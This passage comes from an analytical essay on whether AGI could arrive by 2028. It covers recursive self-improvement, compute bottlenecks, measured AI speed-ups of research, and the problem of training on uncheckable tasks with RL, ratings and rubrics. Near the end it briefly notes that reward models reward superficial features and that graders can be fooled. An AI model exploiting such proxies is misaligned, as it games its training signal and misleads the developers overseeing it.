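Newer data hasn't narrowed the estimate much. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) measure the same parameter, r, as the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by that of research effort. They cite estimates that efficiency grows three- to tenfold a year, while staff at leading companies grows two- to threefold and the total number of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold. If research effort grows between twofold and 3.3-fold a year, r is about 0.9 to 1.6 when efficiency triples each year and 1.9 to 3.3 when it grows tenfold. The pace of algorithmic improvement is the most uncertain input, because outsiders don't know how much compute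 companies have used to train models since 2024.

### Could a shortage of chips stop it?

A million AI researchers who share one company's chips might spend most of their time waiting for experiments to finish. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calls this one of the strongest objections, and examines it with a formula that economists use for production:

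Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here Y is the pace of software progress, K is compute, L is the amount of thinking that goes into research, and α is the weight on compute. The parameter ρ describes how easily thinking can replace compute. If ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero as L grows, so the pace has a ceiling no matter how much thinking is added. With K = 1 and α = ½, the ceiling is 2^(−1/ρ) times the current pace.

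Epoch AI used an estimate of −0.4 from US manufacturing, which puts the ceiling at about six times the current pace. Other estimates from the wider economy put it between two and 100 times that pace.

Forethought's best reply is that research needs experiments, not chips as such, and when algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments. A critic could answer that only experiments close to the size of the largest training runs matter, and that their number stays fixed. But over the previous ten years, the largest runs grew faster than the total supply of AI compute, so the world could run fewer and fewer experiments of that size, and algorithms still kept improving.

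The manufacturing figures are also a poor guide. They come from small changes in the ratio of workers to machines, often about twofold, while automated research would multiply the amount of thinking thousands of times. They also don't capture the effect of smarter workers. The Forethought analysis estimates that ρ is probably between −0.2 and 0, which puts the ceiling at 32 times the current pace or higher. This estimate rests partly on an intuition, formed after talking to AI researchers, that lower ceilings are implausible. The analysis gives a 10–40% chance that software progress alone could bring a 100,000-fold increase in effective training compute within a year.

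A forecast of AGI by 2028 doesn't depend on such an extreme speed-up. Even at the manufacturing ceiling, five years of progress would take ten months, and companies will keep adding chips. So a chip shortage is a strong argument against an explosion, but a much weaker one against a speed-up of two to six times.

### How much is AI speeding up research now?

In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of the company's AI research and development Claude does. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the index uses a scale by Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, AI "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from under 1% in February. More than 90% was at AL3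 or above, and none was at AL5.

The index measures shares of work, not shares of progress. If Claude makes routine analyses easier to get, staff will probably ask for more of them, and Claude's share will rise even if people make just as many decisions as before. Anthropic also works out these shares from Slack messages and other internal records, which may describe some kinds of work better than others.

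Extrapolating from the index is difficult too. Thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes Todd, who calculates that Claude will lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and that full automation could be close by the end of that year. But a straight line from 1% through 26% reaches 100% in February 2028, while an S-shaped curve through the same two points passes 90% in February 2027. Neither projection shows when AI will need no supervision, because the 26% covers only work that a person still supervises.

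OpenAI said in September that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that does well-defined research tasks of a few days under human direction. People still had to help with more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that its agents completed successfully. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, OpenAI aims to have an AI researcher by March 2028. If it succeeds on schedule, that leaves nine months to reach AGI by the end of 2028.

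In its assessment of Anthropic, METR measured the pace of progress by comparing the company's models, including unreleased ones, on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index. Since October 2025, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The growth of training compute hadn't sped up, so it can't explain the change. Infobae reports that METR attributes about 80% of the speed-up to AI, with a lot of uncertainty. If so, AI alone makes Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast (1 + 0.8 × 0.9).

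This was more than many experts expected. According to thezvi, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026. In September, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 found no sustained doubling and put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more. The card for Haiku 5.5 put it at 1.7 times. According to the website Globaia, METR's figure is higher mainly because it includes newer, unreleased models.

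METR's figure has important weaknesses. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate the real improvement. Progress may also have been unusually slow in the earlier period. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR's own team disagreed about some of the conclusions. METR would not be surprised if the true speed-up was 1.3 times or three times.

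Anthropic's staff believe that AI helps them far more than this. In informal polls, those with access to the company's best internal model estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive. METR treats this as very weak evidence. In its May review of Anthropic's risk report, METR (2026) criticised an earlier staff survey for its sample size, framing and coarse questions.

A twelvefold gain for individuals can still mean only a twofold gain for the company. Suppose AI does half of the work 12 times faster and doesn't help with the other half. The whole job takes 54% as long (½ + ½ ÷ 12), which makes it 1.8 times as fast. Even if the first half took no time, the job would be only twice as fast. This is Amdahl's law, and The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that it already applies at Anthropic, where Claude produces so much code that human review has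 become the bottleneck. A commenter on a post by METR's Thomas Kwa describes a similar problem with products. Easier coding lets the commenter's team test more ideas, but good ideas turn up about as often as before.

### Could the loop keep itself going?

Cunningham and colleagues call an acceleration self-sustaining if AI progress would keep speeding up without any growth in staff, chips or other outside inputs. They multiply r by how much research effort increases as models become more capable, and by how much the models' capability increases as algorithms become more efficient. If the product is above 1, the acceleration is self-sustaining.

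They estimate that for this to happen, each extra point on Epoch AI's index must make AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that each point has added 9% since coding agents launched. The index is rising by 14 points a year, so a 9% gain per point makes research about 3.3 times as productive each year, while a 15% gain would make it seven times as productive. So the loop is helping, but it would probably fade if companies stopped adding chips and people.

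Cunningham and colleagues base the 9% on how much AI engineers say the tools help them, so it has some of the same problems as Anthropic's staff polls. They also find ample evidence that the true figure has been rising and don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. Whether the loop becomes self-sustaining may not matter much for AGI by 2028, since companies plan to add chips throughout this period.

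A strong loop could also stall because AI speeds up only part of the work. Suppose a training process has two parts that cost the same, and AI makes one of them 100 times cheaper. The whole process still costs about half as much as before, and making that part even cheaper barely lowers the total. Some improvements also have a low limit. Code that uses 50% of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect "growth spurts", which end unless AI starts to speed up the remaining parts.

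### How good is the feedback in AI research?

The argument for automating AI research before other work assumes that AI research provides good feedback, and some of it does. If an agent rewrites the code that runs a model, a program can check within seconds whether the new version is faster and gives the same outputs. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with this sort of optimisation and less with new model architectures, where results are much more expensive to check.

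A new architecture might do well in a small test and fail at full scale. To be certain, a company has to do a large training run, which can occupy a big data centre for months. Only about eight three-month runs, one after the other, fit between December 2026 and the end of 2028. Companies can reduce the delay by extrapolating from small experiments. OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. Companies can also use efficiency gains to shorten their runs. In Forethought's example, a 30-fold gain could make a run three times shorter and leave a tenfold gain for a larger model.

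Other parts of AI research have no clear score. Lambert, who trains language models, says the work involves a lot of poking around in data and betting on large runs on a hunch. When his team built a model called Tülu 3, a small set of artificial instruction-following data unexpectedly improved its maths and reasoning. He calls this a lucky find and doubts that AI could make it by trial and error on a narrow measure. He thinks such trial and error makes models a bit better but doesn't lead anyone to try something like GPT-3.

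Lambert wrote this in 2025 and also predicted that AI progress would not obviously accelerate. METR's result suggests that he was wrong about acceleration, at least for checkable tasks at one company. He was closer on how people would use AI. He expected researchers and AI to work together, and Anthropic's staff told METR that AI mostly speeds up research by assisting people, although there are signs that it will soon contribute more on its own.

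Agents do much better when their research has a target. Anthropic reports that on a benchmark for reproducing the results of published papers, AI's success rate rose from about 20% in 2024 to nearly the maximum 15 months later. The target was the result already in the paper. Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues also gave agents scored targets in an August 2026 study. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) instead gave agents the questions behind unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. Two cases aren't many, and researchers may be hard to please when someone else answers their question. But these agents could already do the part of the job that an automated coder would do, and that wasn't enough to produce research the original authors would accept.

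Researchers often call the missing ability "research taste", the judgement to pick problems that matter and to abandon an approach that isn't working. AI's taste may be improving. The news site gentic.news describes a test in which Anthropic compared a model's proposed next step in a research session with the step a person chose. The best model's choice was better 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. This is some evidence that AI can learn taste, but choosing the next step is easier than choosing a project that will use thousands of chips for months. A poor next step shows up quickly, while choosing a project is a messy task, like the clinic company's choice of market.

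Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said METR had concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

### Are two years enough?

The AI Futures Project expects the automated coder in about 2027 at the earliest and AGI one to three years later, so AGI by the end of 2028 requires both an early automated coder and a short gap after it. If the coder arrives in mid-2027, AGI has to follow within 18 months. If it arrives after December 2027, even a one-year gap is too long. thezvi argues that METR's findings put the world several months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario, which makes an early automated coder more plausible but doesn't shorten the gap between the coder and AGI.

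By a rough calculation, the loop could help fit about four years of normal progress into 2027 and 2028. Suppose progress in 2027 is twice as fast as the long-run trend, in line with METR's estimate for Anthropic, and an automated researcher arrives at the end of the year. If r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month, software improves about 30-fold in 2028, and a fourfold increase in training compute brings the total to 120-fold. Effective compute normally grows about 12-fold a year, so 2028 would bring nearly two years of progress (12² = 144). Added to the two years of progress in 2027, that would bring AI to about the level that the trend would otherwise reach at the end of 2030.

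That is close to Todd's early 2030s, but it's a favourable scenario, with near-complete automation of AI research within 13 months. If r were 2 instead, software could improve far more than 30-fold in 2028, and the length of training runs would probably become the main limit. If the automated researcher arrived a year later, it would come too late to have much effect before the deadline.

The calculation also treats AI progress as a single quantity. Cunningham and colleagues separate "narrow" capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from "broad" ones, which matter for the rest of the economy. The loop needs only the narrow kind. AI could improve at optimising code and training runs, and at much of mathematics, faster than at choosing a product or managing a team. They think broad capabilities could fall behind if those depend on scarce data. An automated researcher might find a way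 to learn from much less data, but it might still need data from the real world to teach AI other jobs.

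## Why would missing feedback keep AGI from arriving by 2028?

The main argument against AGI by 2028 is about those other jobs. Its supporters can accept that AI will soon write better code and prove harder theorems than any person. They doubt that it will become a good product manager, because product managers get little feedback on how well they did, and they get it late.

Writing for 80,000 Hours, Todd says the strongest case against impressive progress by 2030 is that AI will stay poor at long, ill-defined tasks that need a lot of context. On this argument, nobody can check the answers quickly enough for RL, and the training data contains few examples of such work. Most office jobs include a lot of this work. AI would then remain a very knowledgeable assistant, and the pace of the economy and of science would still depend on people.

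### The premises

The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Most of AI's recent gains came from RL on checkable tasks.
2. Much valuable work is not checkable.
3. Training on checkable tasks transfers only weakly to messy ones.
4. The uncheckable parts of a job hold up the rest of it.
5. So AGI will arrive after 2028.

There is good evidence that RL drove much of the recent progress. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, wrote in a review of 2025 that RL on automatically verifiable rewards had become the major new stage of training (quoted in Willison, 2025). In another passage that Willison quotes, Karpathy gives such rewards as one reason for AI's "dramatic strides" in programming. But pretraining has improved too, and it covers every subject people write about. The premise would be false if a larger pretraining run, with no extra RL, improved a model as much as recent models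 have. Anthropic's Mythos, whose high scores probably came from such a run, is a partial counterexample.

It is harder to establish how much work is uncheckable. Todd points out that software engineers spend a lot of their time figuring out what to build, coordinating with colleagues and understanding huge code bases. A job-by-job count could refute the premise if it showed that a program, or an expert taking a quick look, could score nearly everything people do at work. Some work also becomes easier to check over time. A long proof can take mathematicians months to check, but a computer can check one written in Lean. Companies hope to make more work checkable by having models grade what no program can.

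The two sides disagree most about transfer. In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, Tsvi debates it with Abram, who by Tsvi's account gives rapidly self-improving general AI about a 50% chance by 2029. Abram expects some of the reasoning that RL teaches on gradable tasks to carry over to others. Tsvi asks why we should expect success to extend to truly new kinds of task. A direct test would be to give a model RL only on maths and code, and compare it before and after on business decisions whose results the testers know and the model doesn't. If the model improved a lot, the objection from missing feedback would fail.

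The claim that uncheckable parts delay the automation of whole jobs would be wrong if companies could hand over those jobs to an AI that was good only at the checkable parts, perhaps by reorganising the work around it.

Even if all four premises are true, they don't imply a date. Todd mentions that AI could improve more slowly at messy work, or start from so low a level that even fast improvement isn't enough to meet a deadline. Suppose AI can reliably do messy tasks of one hour in December 2026. If that length doubles every four months, it reaches 76 hours by the end of 2028, nearly two working weeks. If it doubles every eight months, it reaches less than nine hours. An AI that starts at 15 minutes reaches 19 hours at the faster rate and about two at the slower one. So people who make this argument need to show that transfer is weak enough that two years of fast progress on checkable tasks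 would still leave AI short of AGI.

### Cotra's horizon length

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, made a version of this argument before reasoning models existed, in her 2020 draft report *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*. TAI stands for transformative AI, which would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra used comparisons with the human brain to estimate how much compute it would take to train such a system. Her estimate depends heavily on what she called the effective horizon length, the average amount of experience a model needs before anyone can tell whether a change to it helped or hurt.

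In simplified form, her formula is

C = F × H × N

where C is the compute for training, F is the compute that runs the model for one second of experience, H is the horizon in seconds, and N is the number of examples the model needs, which grows with its size. When a model predicts the next word, H is about a second, since the text immediately shows whether the prediction was right. When it runs a year-long project, H could be as long as a year.

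The compute needed for training is proportional to the horizon, H. Going from a horizon of one second to a working month of 167 hours takes about 600,000 times more compute. Effective compute grows about 12-fold a year, so this would take 5.4 years if developers used all of that growth for longer horizons. But developers already train agents on tasks much longer than a second. At the same rate, going from an hour to a working month, a 167-fold increase, would take about two years, and going from an hour to a working year would take about three. By this formula, long horizons would delay AGI, possibly past 2028, but not by decades.

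The formula probably overstates the problem because it assumes a model learns everything at the longest horizon. Language models learn most of what they know by predicting one word at a time, and then need much less training to use that knowledge in tasks that take hours. In a 2022 update, Cotra gave more weight to short horizons and moved her median date for transformative AI from about 2050 to about 2040.

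The formula also leaves out how long developers have to wait for feedback, because H counts only how much the model has to process. An agent can get through a month's worth of programming in hours, but to find out whether customers renew their contracts next month, it has to wait until then.

### Karpathy on what AI can practise

Karpathy's *Verifiability* turns the argument into a rule for predicting which jobs AI will change first. In the 1980s, he writes, the best predictor of whether a computer could take over a task was whether a programmer could specify the steps, as with typing or bookkeeping. He says the best predictor now is whether a machine can verify the result, because AI can then practise the task.

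Karpathy thinks an environment for practice must be resettable, so the AI can start again; efficient, so it can make many attempts; and rewardable, so an automated process can score each attempt. Fixing the shop's sales-tax bug meets all three conditions, but the clinic company's choice of market meets none.

Karpathy writes that if AI can't practise a task, it has to pick up the skill from training on other things, "fingers crossed", or from weaker methods such as imitating people. He expects creative and strategic work to lag, along with tasks that mix real-world knowledge, context and common sense. Wei reaches a similar view in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*. He looks forward to AI solving anything we can measure, and expects its abilities to be uneven as a result.

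Karpathy also thinks that RL gets little out of the feedback it has. In October 2025 he gave Patel the example of a model that makes 100 attempts at a maths problem and reaches the right answer in three. Training reinforces every step in those three attempts, including any wrong turns before the solution. He compares this to "sucking supervision through a straw", because minutes of work yield one number. A person who solved the problem would look back over the work and decide which parts had gone well.

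Grading every step would help, but Karpathy saw no obvious way to automate partial credit, and a model that assigns it can be fooled. He expected researchers to find better methods and guessed that the field needed three to five more advances of that size.

His own record shows why it is risky to predict a date from such an argument. In the same interview, he said coding agents had been no net help with his latest project because it didn't resemble the code they had seen in training. Two months later, according to 80,000 Hours, he tried newer agents and wrote that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer. He may have been right about how RL works and still underestimated how far companies could get with it. But the agents surprised him at programming, which they can practise, so this is weaker evidence about how they will do at strategy or management.

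### An estimate in months

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), which accompanied AI 2027, estimates how long AI would take to learn to work without external feedback. It starts from the point when AI matches the best people on RE-Bench, a set of automatically scored AI research tasks. It then lists the gaps between such a system and a superhuman coder, and estimates how many months each would take to close at the 2024 pace of progress.

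Before crossing the feedback gap, the AI can do month-long software projects in a large code base if it has clear instructions and tests. After crossing it, the AI can do the same projects with no tests and only a vague description of what to deliver. The forecasting company FutureSearch contributed its own estimates.

| Forecaster | Median size of the feedback gap | 80% interval | Share of all gaps, adding up the medians |
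|---|---|---|---|
| Jurkovic | 3 months | 0.5 to 18 months | 9% |
| Lifland | 6 months | 0.8 to 45 months | 14% |
| FutureSearch | 18.3 months | 1.7 to 58 months | 25% |

The forecasters used an ingenious but rough method to gauge how much agents depended on outside feedback. Because RE-Bench scores each attempt, an agent can make several and submit the best one. The forecasters looked at how much worse agents did without this option.

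Lifland's and Jurkovic's median estimates leave plenty of time before the end of 2028, and AI now improves faster than in 2024. But their uncertainty is enormous. Lifland's interval implies about a 19% chance that closing this gap alone would take more than two years at the 2024 pace. FutureSearch considered missing feedback the largest gap. In *Superhuman coding in AI 2027*, its forecasters roughly accepted the date for matching people on RE-Bench, but thought such a system might still be very far from doing a coder's real job.

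These estimates may also be too low for AGI, because they concern only software. A programmer without tests can still run the program and see whether it crashes, but a manager who has just reorganised a department has no comparable check. *Comments on AI 2027* objects that forecasters who list gaps tend to discover more of them once AI has crossed the first ones. The forecast allows for this with a separate gap for unknown problems, to which Lifland gave a median of 5.5 months. The forecasters, who replaced the whole model in December 2025, acknowledge that it relied heavily on intuition.

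### How many attempts does noise cost?

Noisy, sparse and delayed feedback each slow learning in a different way. When feedback is noisy, a learner needs many attempts to tell good choices from bad ones.

Suppose an AI sells software by phone and is trying out two sales pitches. One wins the customer 50% of the time and the other 55%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of seeing a difference where there is none, the number of calls it needs for each pitch is

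n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates, 1.96 comes from the 5% risk, and 0.84 from the 80% chance. The answer is about 1,560 calls for each pitch.

If 20% of successful calls are recorded as failures and 20% of failed calls as successes, the better pitch appears to succeed 53% of the time (0.8 × 55% + 0.2 × 45%), while the other appears to succeed 50% of the time. The recorded difference shrinks from five percentage points to three, so the AI needs about 4,350 calls for each pitch. If the error rate is 40%, the difference is one point and the AI needs about 39,000 calls for each pitch.

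A large call centre could make 8,700 calls within days. The clinic company chooses a market once a year, so it will never collect 1,560 results for each option. It also cannot easily use results from other companies, because their products and competitors are different.

Big differences are much easier to detect. If one strategy succeeds 70% of the time and the other 50%, about 90 attempts at each are enough to tell which is better. AI could therefore learn to avoid serious mistakes long before it could choose between two reasonable plans. It also doesn't need to be sure about any single choice, because RL averages over thousands of results, and each can push the model slightly in the right direction even if it is inconclusive alone. Noise is therefore mostly a problem when attempts are hard to repeat, such as when each one takes a year or requires a new customer.

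### One bit per attempt

Even a perfectly accurate score may contain very little information. A pass-or-fail result carries at most one bit, as much as the flip of a fair coin, and it carries less if the result was easy to predict. When the model succeeds with probability p, the average information per attempt, in bits, is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

| Success rate | Information per attempt | Attempts for one bit |
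|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 bit | 1 |
| 10% | 0.47 bits | 2 |
| 1% | 0.08 bits | 12 |
| 0.1% | 0.011 bits | 88 |

If a model succeeds on average once in 1,000 attempts, there is a 37% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) that 1,000 attempts will include no successes, leaving RL with nothing to reinforce. Developers avoid this by choosing tasks that the model gets right about half the time. This is possible with maths problems, which come in every level of difficulty, but it would be much harder to find many companies that are each difficult enough to run, but not too difficult. The formula is symmetrical, so a model that succeeds 99% of the time learns as little per attempt (0.08 bits) as one that succeeds 1% of the time. It therefore takes many attempts to turn a fairly reliable model into a very reliable one.

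The philosopher Toby Ord compared reinforcement learning (RL) with pretraining in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025). In pretraining, the model learns from every token. A token can carry up to 16 bits of information because there are tens of thousands of possible tokens, but most are fairly predictable from the preceding text, so Ord estimates about three bits per token for most of training. In RL, a reasoning model of 2025 might write 10,000 tokens to solve a maths problem and get one bit of information back. He guesses that it would write about a million tokens for a task that takes a person an hour and a half.

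Pretraining offers about three million times more information per token than RL when each RL attempt takes a million tokens, and the gap widens as tasks get longer. Ord cites the software entrepreneur Steve Newman, who points out that a model would learn slowly if each month-long project taught it a single bit.

Ord cautions that his figures are upper limits, and that a model may learn less from either method. He adds that developers can give partial credit, which carries more than one bit. He also notes that a bit about whether the model succeeded is usually more useful than a bit about the wording of a hasty internet forum comment.

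RL has clearly worked very well on maths and code despite this large disadvantage. Ord explains this by saying that RL teaches narrow skills in depth, while pretraining teaches a little about everything. DeepMind hoped that its Atari-playing agents would use what they learned from one game to play others, but training on one game usually made it harder to learn another. The company also had a system that was superhuman at Go but couldn't have beaten a child at tic-tac-toe. When GPT-3 and GPT-4 came out, users found abilities that the developers hadn't known about. Ord expects fewer such surprises as training relies more on RL, because companies choose what to train with RL and the model learns less about everything else.

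If he is right, the low information content of RL supports the premise that transfer is weak. But he offers this as a hypothesis, and the Atari and Go systems had no pretraining. A language model starts RL with broad knowledge of the world, which could make it much easier to transfer skills between subjects.

Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* makes a related argument from OpenAI's published results. In one chart for o1, letting the model think 100 times longer raised its score on a maths competition from about 20% to 80%, while using 100 times more compute for RL raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, matching the gain from thinking 100 times longer would take 10,000 times more RL compute. The online version, *How well does RL scale*, estimates that an improvement as large as that from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take about a million times more RL compute.

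Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that these numbers rest on very little data. OpenAI removed the values from the compute axis of its chart, and outsiders have only a few points for estimating the slope. Better methods can also change the slope. In one study of smaller models, a newer RL method gained more than twice as much from each increase in compute as an older one. OpenAI also had little reason to make RL efficient when it was a small part of the budget. Epoch AI adds that companies have since put much of their effort into applying RL to new subjects instead of pushing it as far as possible in maths and code.

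This reply doesn't address the information limit, which holds for any pass-or-fail score. The results of 2026 are more relevant. The best 50% time horizon rose from about an hour and a half for o3, the model Ord used for his estimate, to more than 16 hours. Companies made that progress with the same limited feedback, since they could run as many attempts as they could pay for. One bit per attempt is therefore a barrier when each attempt needs a real customer, patient or employee, but not when it needs only compute, and better chips won't make attempts with real people cheaper.

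### Four rounds before 2029

More compute can't shorten a delay in feedback either. If the result of a decision takes six months to arrive, only four rounds of learning fit into the 25 months from the start of December 2026 to the end of 2028.

| Time until the result arrives | Rounds before the end of 2028 |
|---|---|
| One day | 762 |
| One week | 108 |
| One month | 25 |
| Three months | 8 |
| Six months | 4 |
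| One year | 2 |

A company could make 10,000 attempts in parallel in each round. This would deal with the noise and show which of the 10,000 choices worked best, but the model could use what it learned only in the next round. Suppose an AI learns to run a sales team and finds after six months that its bonus scheme makes staff neglect old customers. It tries a new scheme, and after another six months it finds that the best staff have left. It couldn't have discovered the second problem while it still had the first. Starting a new batch every month wouldn't help much, because each month's results would come from a version of the AI that was six months out of date. If each lesson depended on the one before, the AI could still learn only four in sequence.

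Four rounds may be enough for some skills. A new manager often improves a lot in two years, and an AI could learn much more than a manager from each round if the round includes 10,000 cases. Results also arrive in stages. Staff complain within weeks, long before they resign, so an AI that knows which early signs matter doesn't have to wait for the final result.

Training on old records is another way around the delay. A company that kept good files already knows how its decisions of the past ten years turned out, and a model could learn from thousands of such companies at once. But the files only show what happened after the choices people made, not what would have happened if they had chosen differently. Some kinds of work also leave hardly any records. *AI won’t achieve general intelligence through scaling*, a sceptical essay from November 2025, gives psychotherapy and high-stakes negotiations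 behind closed doors as examples. Because of privacy, recordings of therapy are so scarce that professors have trouble showing real sessions even to their own students.

Delay is the strongest of these obstacles for a forecast about 2028. Companies can pay for more attempts and can often collect more detailed scores, but they can't fit more than four six-month rounds in before 2029. Delay counts against AGI by 2028 only to the extent that AI needs new long-term results. If records, early signs and skills from other tasks are enough, the number of rounds hardly matters.

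### Half a job, ten times faster

An AI that can't do messy tasks may still be extremely useful, but it speeds up a whole job less than one might expect. By Amdahl's law, which already limits Anthropic's gains from AI, speeding up a fraction f of the work by a factor of s makes the whole job

1 / [(1 − f) + f/s]

times as fast. In Todd's example, coding is half of a software engineer's job and AI makes it ten times faster, so the whole job is 1.8 times as fast (1 / 0.55). Even if AI sped up 90% of the job tenfold, the whole would be only 5.3 times as fast.

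Todd describes how this could slow AI progress. Once AI has automated the checkable tasks, further improvements at those tasks become less and less valuable. Revenue stops growing, free models catch up with the paid ones, and companies can no longer afford to triple their compute every year. That would seriously threaten the trends behind the 2028 forecast, but there was no sign of it by September 2026, when revenue was growing faster than ever.

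The fractions aren't fixed, because people change how they work when part of it gets faster. If software takes days to write instead of months, the clinic company can build both versions of its product and give each to 20 clinics, instead of arguing about which to build. That replaces some of the judgement with an experiment, but with only 20 clinics in each group, the company could notice a disastrous product but not a slightly worse one.

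The bottleneck matters for AGI mainly because an AI that can't do the messy half of a software engineer's job falls short of doing almost all cognitive tasks, however fast it is at the rest. The bottleneck also applies to AI research, but an AI can contribute to the self-improvement loop without being a complete researcher. In the debate with Tsvi, Abram argues that language models can keep many of their weaknesses as long as they improve at the skills that speed up AI research, because better AI researchers can fix the weaknesses later. Whether AGI arrives by 2028 then depends on timing, since those fixes would have to come within about two years.

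### People learn from poor feedback too

Todd briefly points out that people already do messy work well, learning from the same noisy, delayed results. An executive who has chosen ten markets in 20 years has had at most ten bits of pass-or-fail feedback. If people can learn messy office jobs with a few decades of practice, AI should in principle be able to do the same.

The blogger bturtel suggests that AI might reach human level by learning what people already know, and need real-world feedback only to discover things that nobody could teach it. A commenter goes further and argues that the best human minds reach the top of their fields with very little real-world feedback, so existing data should be enough for AI to do the same. Much of a good manager's skill comes from books, colleagues and other people's mistakes, and language models are trained on far more writing about management than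 any manager has read.

AGI also only has to match skilled humans. Where feedback is very poor, people don't learn much from it either, and an experienced professional may be only slightly better than a well-read beginner. AI would therefore have less skill to match in the work where it would be hardest for it to improve. Thousands of copies of an AI could also work at the same time and pool what they learn, giving them more experience than a person gets in one career.

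People can learn a lot from a few examples, an ability called sample efficiency that AI lacks. The sceptical essay of November 2025 illustrates this with AlphaStar, DeepMind's system for the strategy game StarCraft II. After studying many human games, AlphaStar played the equivalent of 60,000 years against itself to reach the level of the best players. The essay's generous estimate for a human professional is 23 years of practice, based on playing 16 hours a day from birth to the age of 35. By this estimate, people learn about 2,600 times faster, and they also adapt when opponents change their tactics. The author puts the chance of AGI before 2033 at well under one in 1,000.

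That probability is hard to defend. AlphaStar had no general knowledge to build on, so it is a poor guide to what a language model needs. The mathematical problems solved in 2026 also refute the essay's claim that no language model has ever produced a correct new idea in any scientific field. The difference in sample efficiency is real but may be shrinking. Abram cites the BabyLM Challenge, in which researchers train language models on about as much text as a child hears or reads. With changes to the design and repeated passes over the data, such models have reached the level of GPT-2. That is encouraging, though GPT-2 was far less capable than a child in most respects.

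Tsvi answers the comparison with people differently. Evolution searched for good ways to learn over an enormous span of time, with plenty of feedback about which ones worked. A person who learns management from ten decisions is using the result of that search. If so, human learning shows that a mind can do messy work after little practice, but not that AI companies are close to building such a mind. Todd lists the inability to learn from small amounts of data, and to keep learning after training, among the main weaknesses that researchers are now trying to fix. In January 2026, Hassabis said that the ability to keep learning was one of the innovations AGI would probably need.

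## Can models be trained where no automatic check exists?

Developers can replace the missing feedback with something that arrives sooner, rather than wait for a model that can learn from ten decisions, as a manager does. They can pay people to rate answers, have another model grade them, train on recorded expert work, build a practice workplace, or divide a long task into pieces that a program can check. If these substitutes are good enough, developers can train models on much of the work that, according to the objection, can't be checked.

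These methods all rely on a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the result the developer wants. How well they work depends on how long a model can train on the proxy before higher scores stop bringing better results.

### Ratings and recordings

When developers train on human ratings, as they did with early chatbots, they usually build a reward model that predicts which of two replies a rater would pick, and use its predictions as scores in reinforcement learning.

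RL needs too many answers for people to score them all. An experiment with 20,000 questions and 16 attempts at each produces 320,000 answers in a single pass. At five minutes per answer, rating them would take one person about 27,000 hours, or 13 working years. A reward model is much faster, but *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points out that reward models often reward superficial features, such as length and formatting. Raters can also judge only what they are shown. The head of the clinic company could pick the more convincing of two strategy memos without knowing which strategy would earn more.

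A model can learn to reproduce experts' written work. Every word provides feedback, as in pretraining, but experts are expensive and the record usually contains only the finished product. A strategy memo shows which market the company chose, but rarely the options its managers rejected or the mistakes they caught. When Gunjal and colleagues trained a small model to imitate expert answers to medical questions, it scored 20.4% on a test where their best method reached 35.9%.

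### From a checklist to a score

That better method uses rubrics, which are checklists of what a good answer to a particular question should contain. Gunjal and colleagues gave a model a question and a reference answer, and had it write seven to 20 criteria, each with a label for its importance. They turned the labels into weights and calculated the score as

R = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

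where w is the weight of a criterion, and c is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if it doesn't.

One of their questions asks how much sodium bicarbonate a patient with dangerously acidic blood should get in the first four hours. The usual formula gives 780 milliequivalents (mEq), but the reference answer is to start with about 150, because correcting the acidity too fast is risky. Suppose a model does the calculation correctly and recommends all 780.

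| Criterion, in brief | Label | Weight | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the right formula | Essential | 1.0 | Yes |
| Recommends about 150 mEq at first | Essential | 1.0 | No |
| Explains why to correct only part of the problem | Important | 0.7 | No |
| Shows the calculation | Important | 0.7 | Yes |
| Uses the patient's data accurately | Important | 0.7 | Yes |
| Explains what the test result means for treatment | Optional | 0.3 | No |
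| Mentions the danger of correcting too fast | Pitfall | 0.9 | No |

The answer scores 2.4 out of 5.3, or 45%, although it gets the dose wrong.

In training, the model writes 16 answers to each question and a cheap model, GPT-4o-mini, grades them. The RL algorithm then compares each score with the others:

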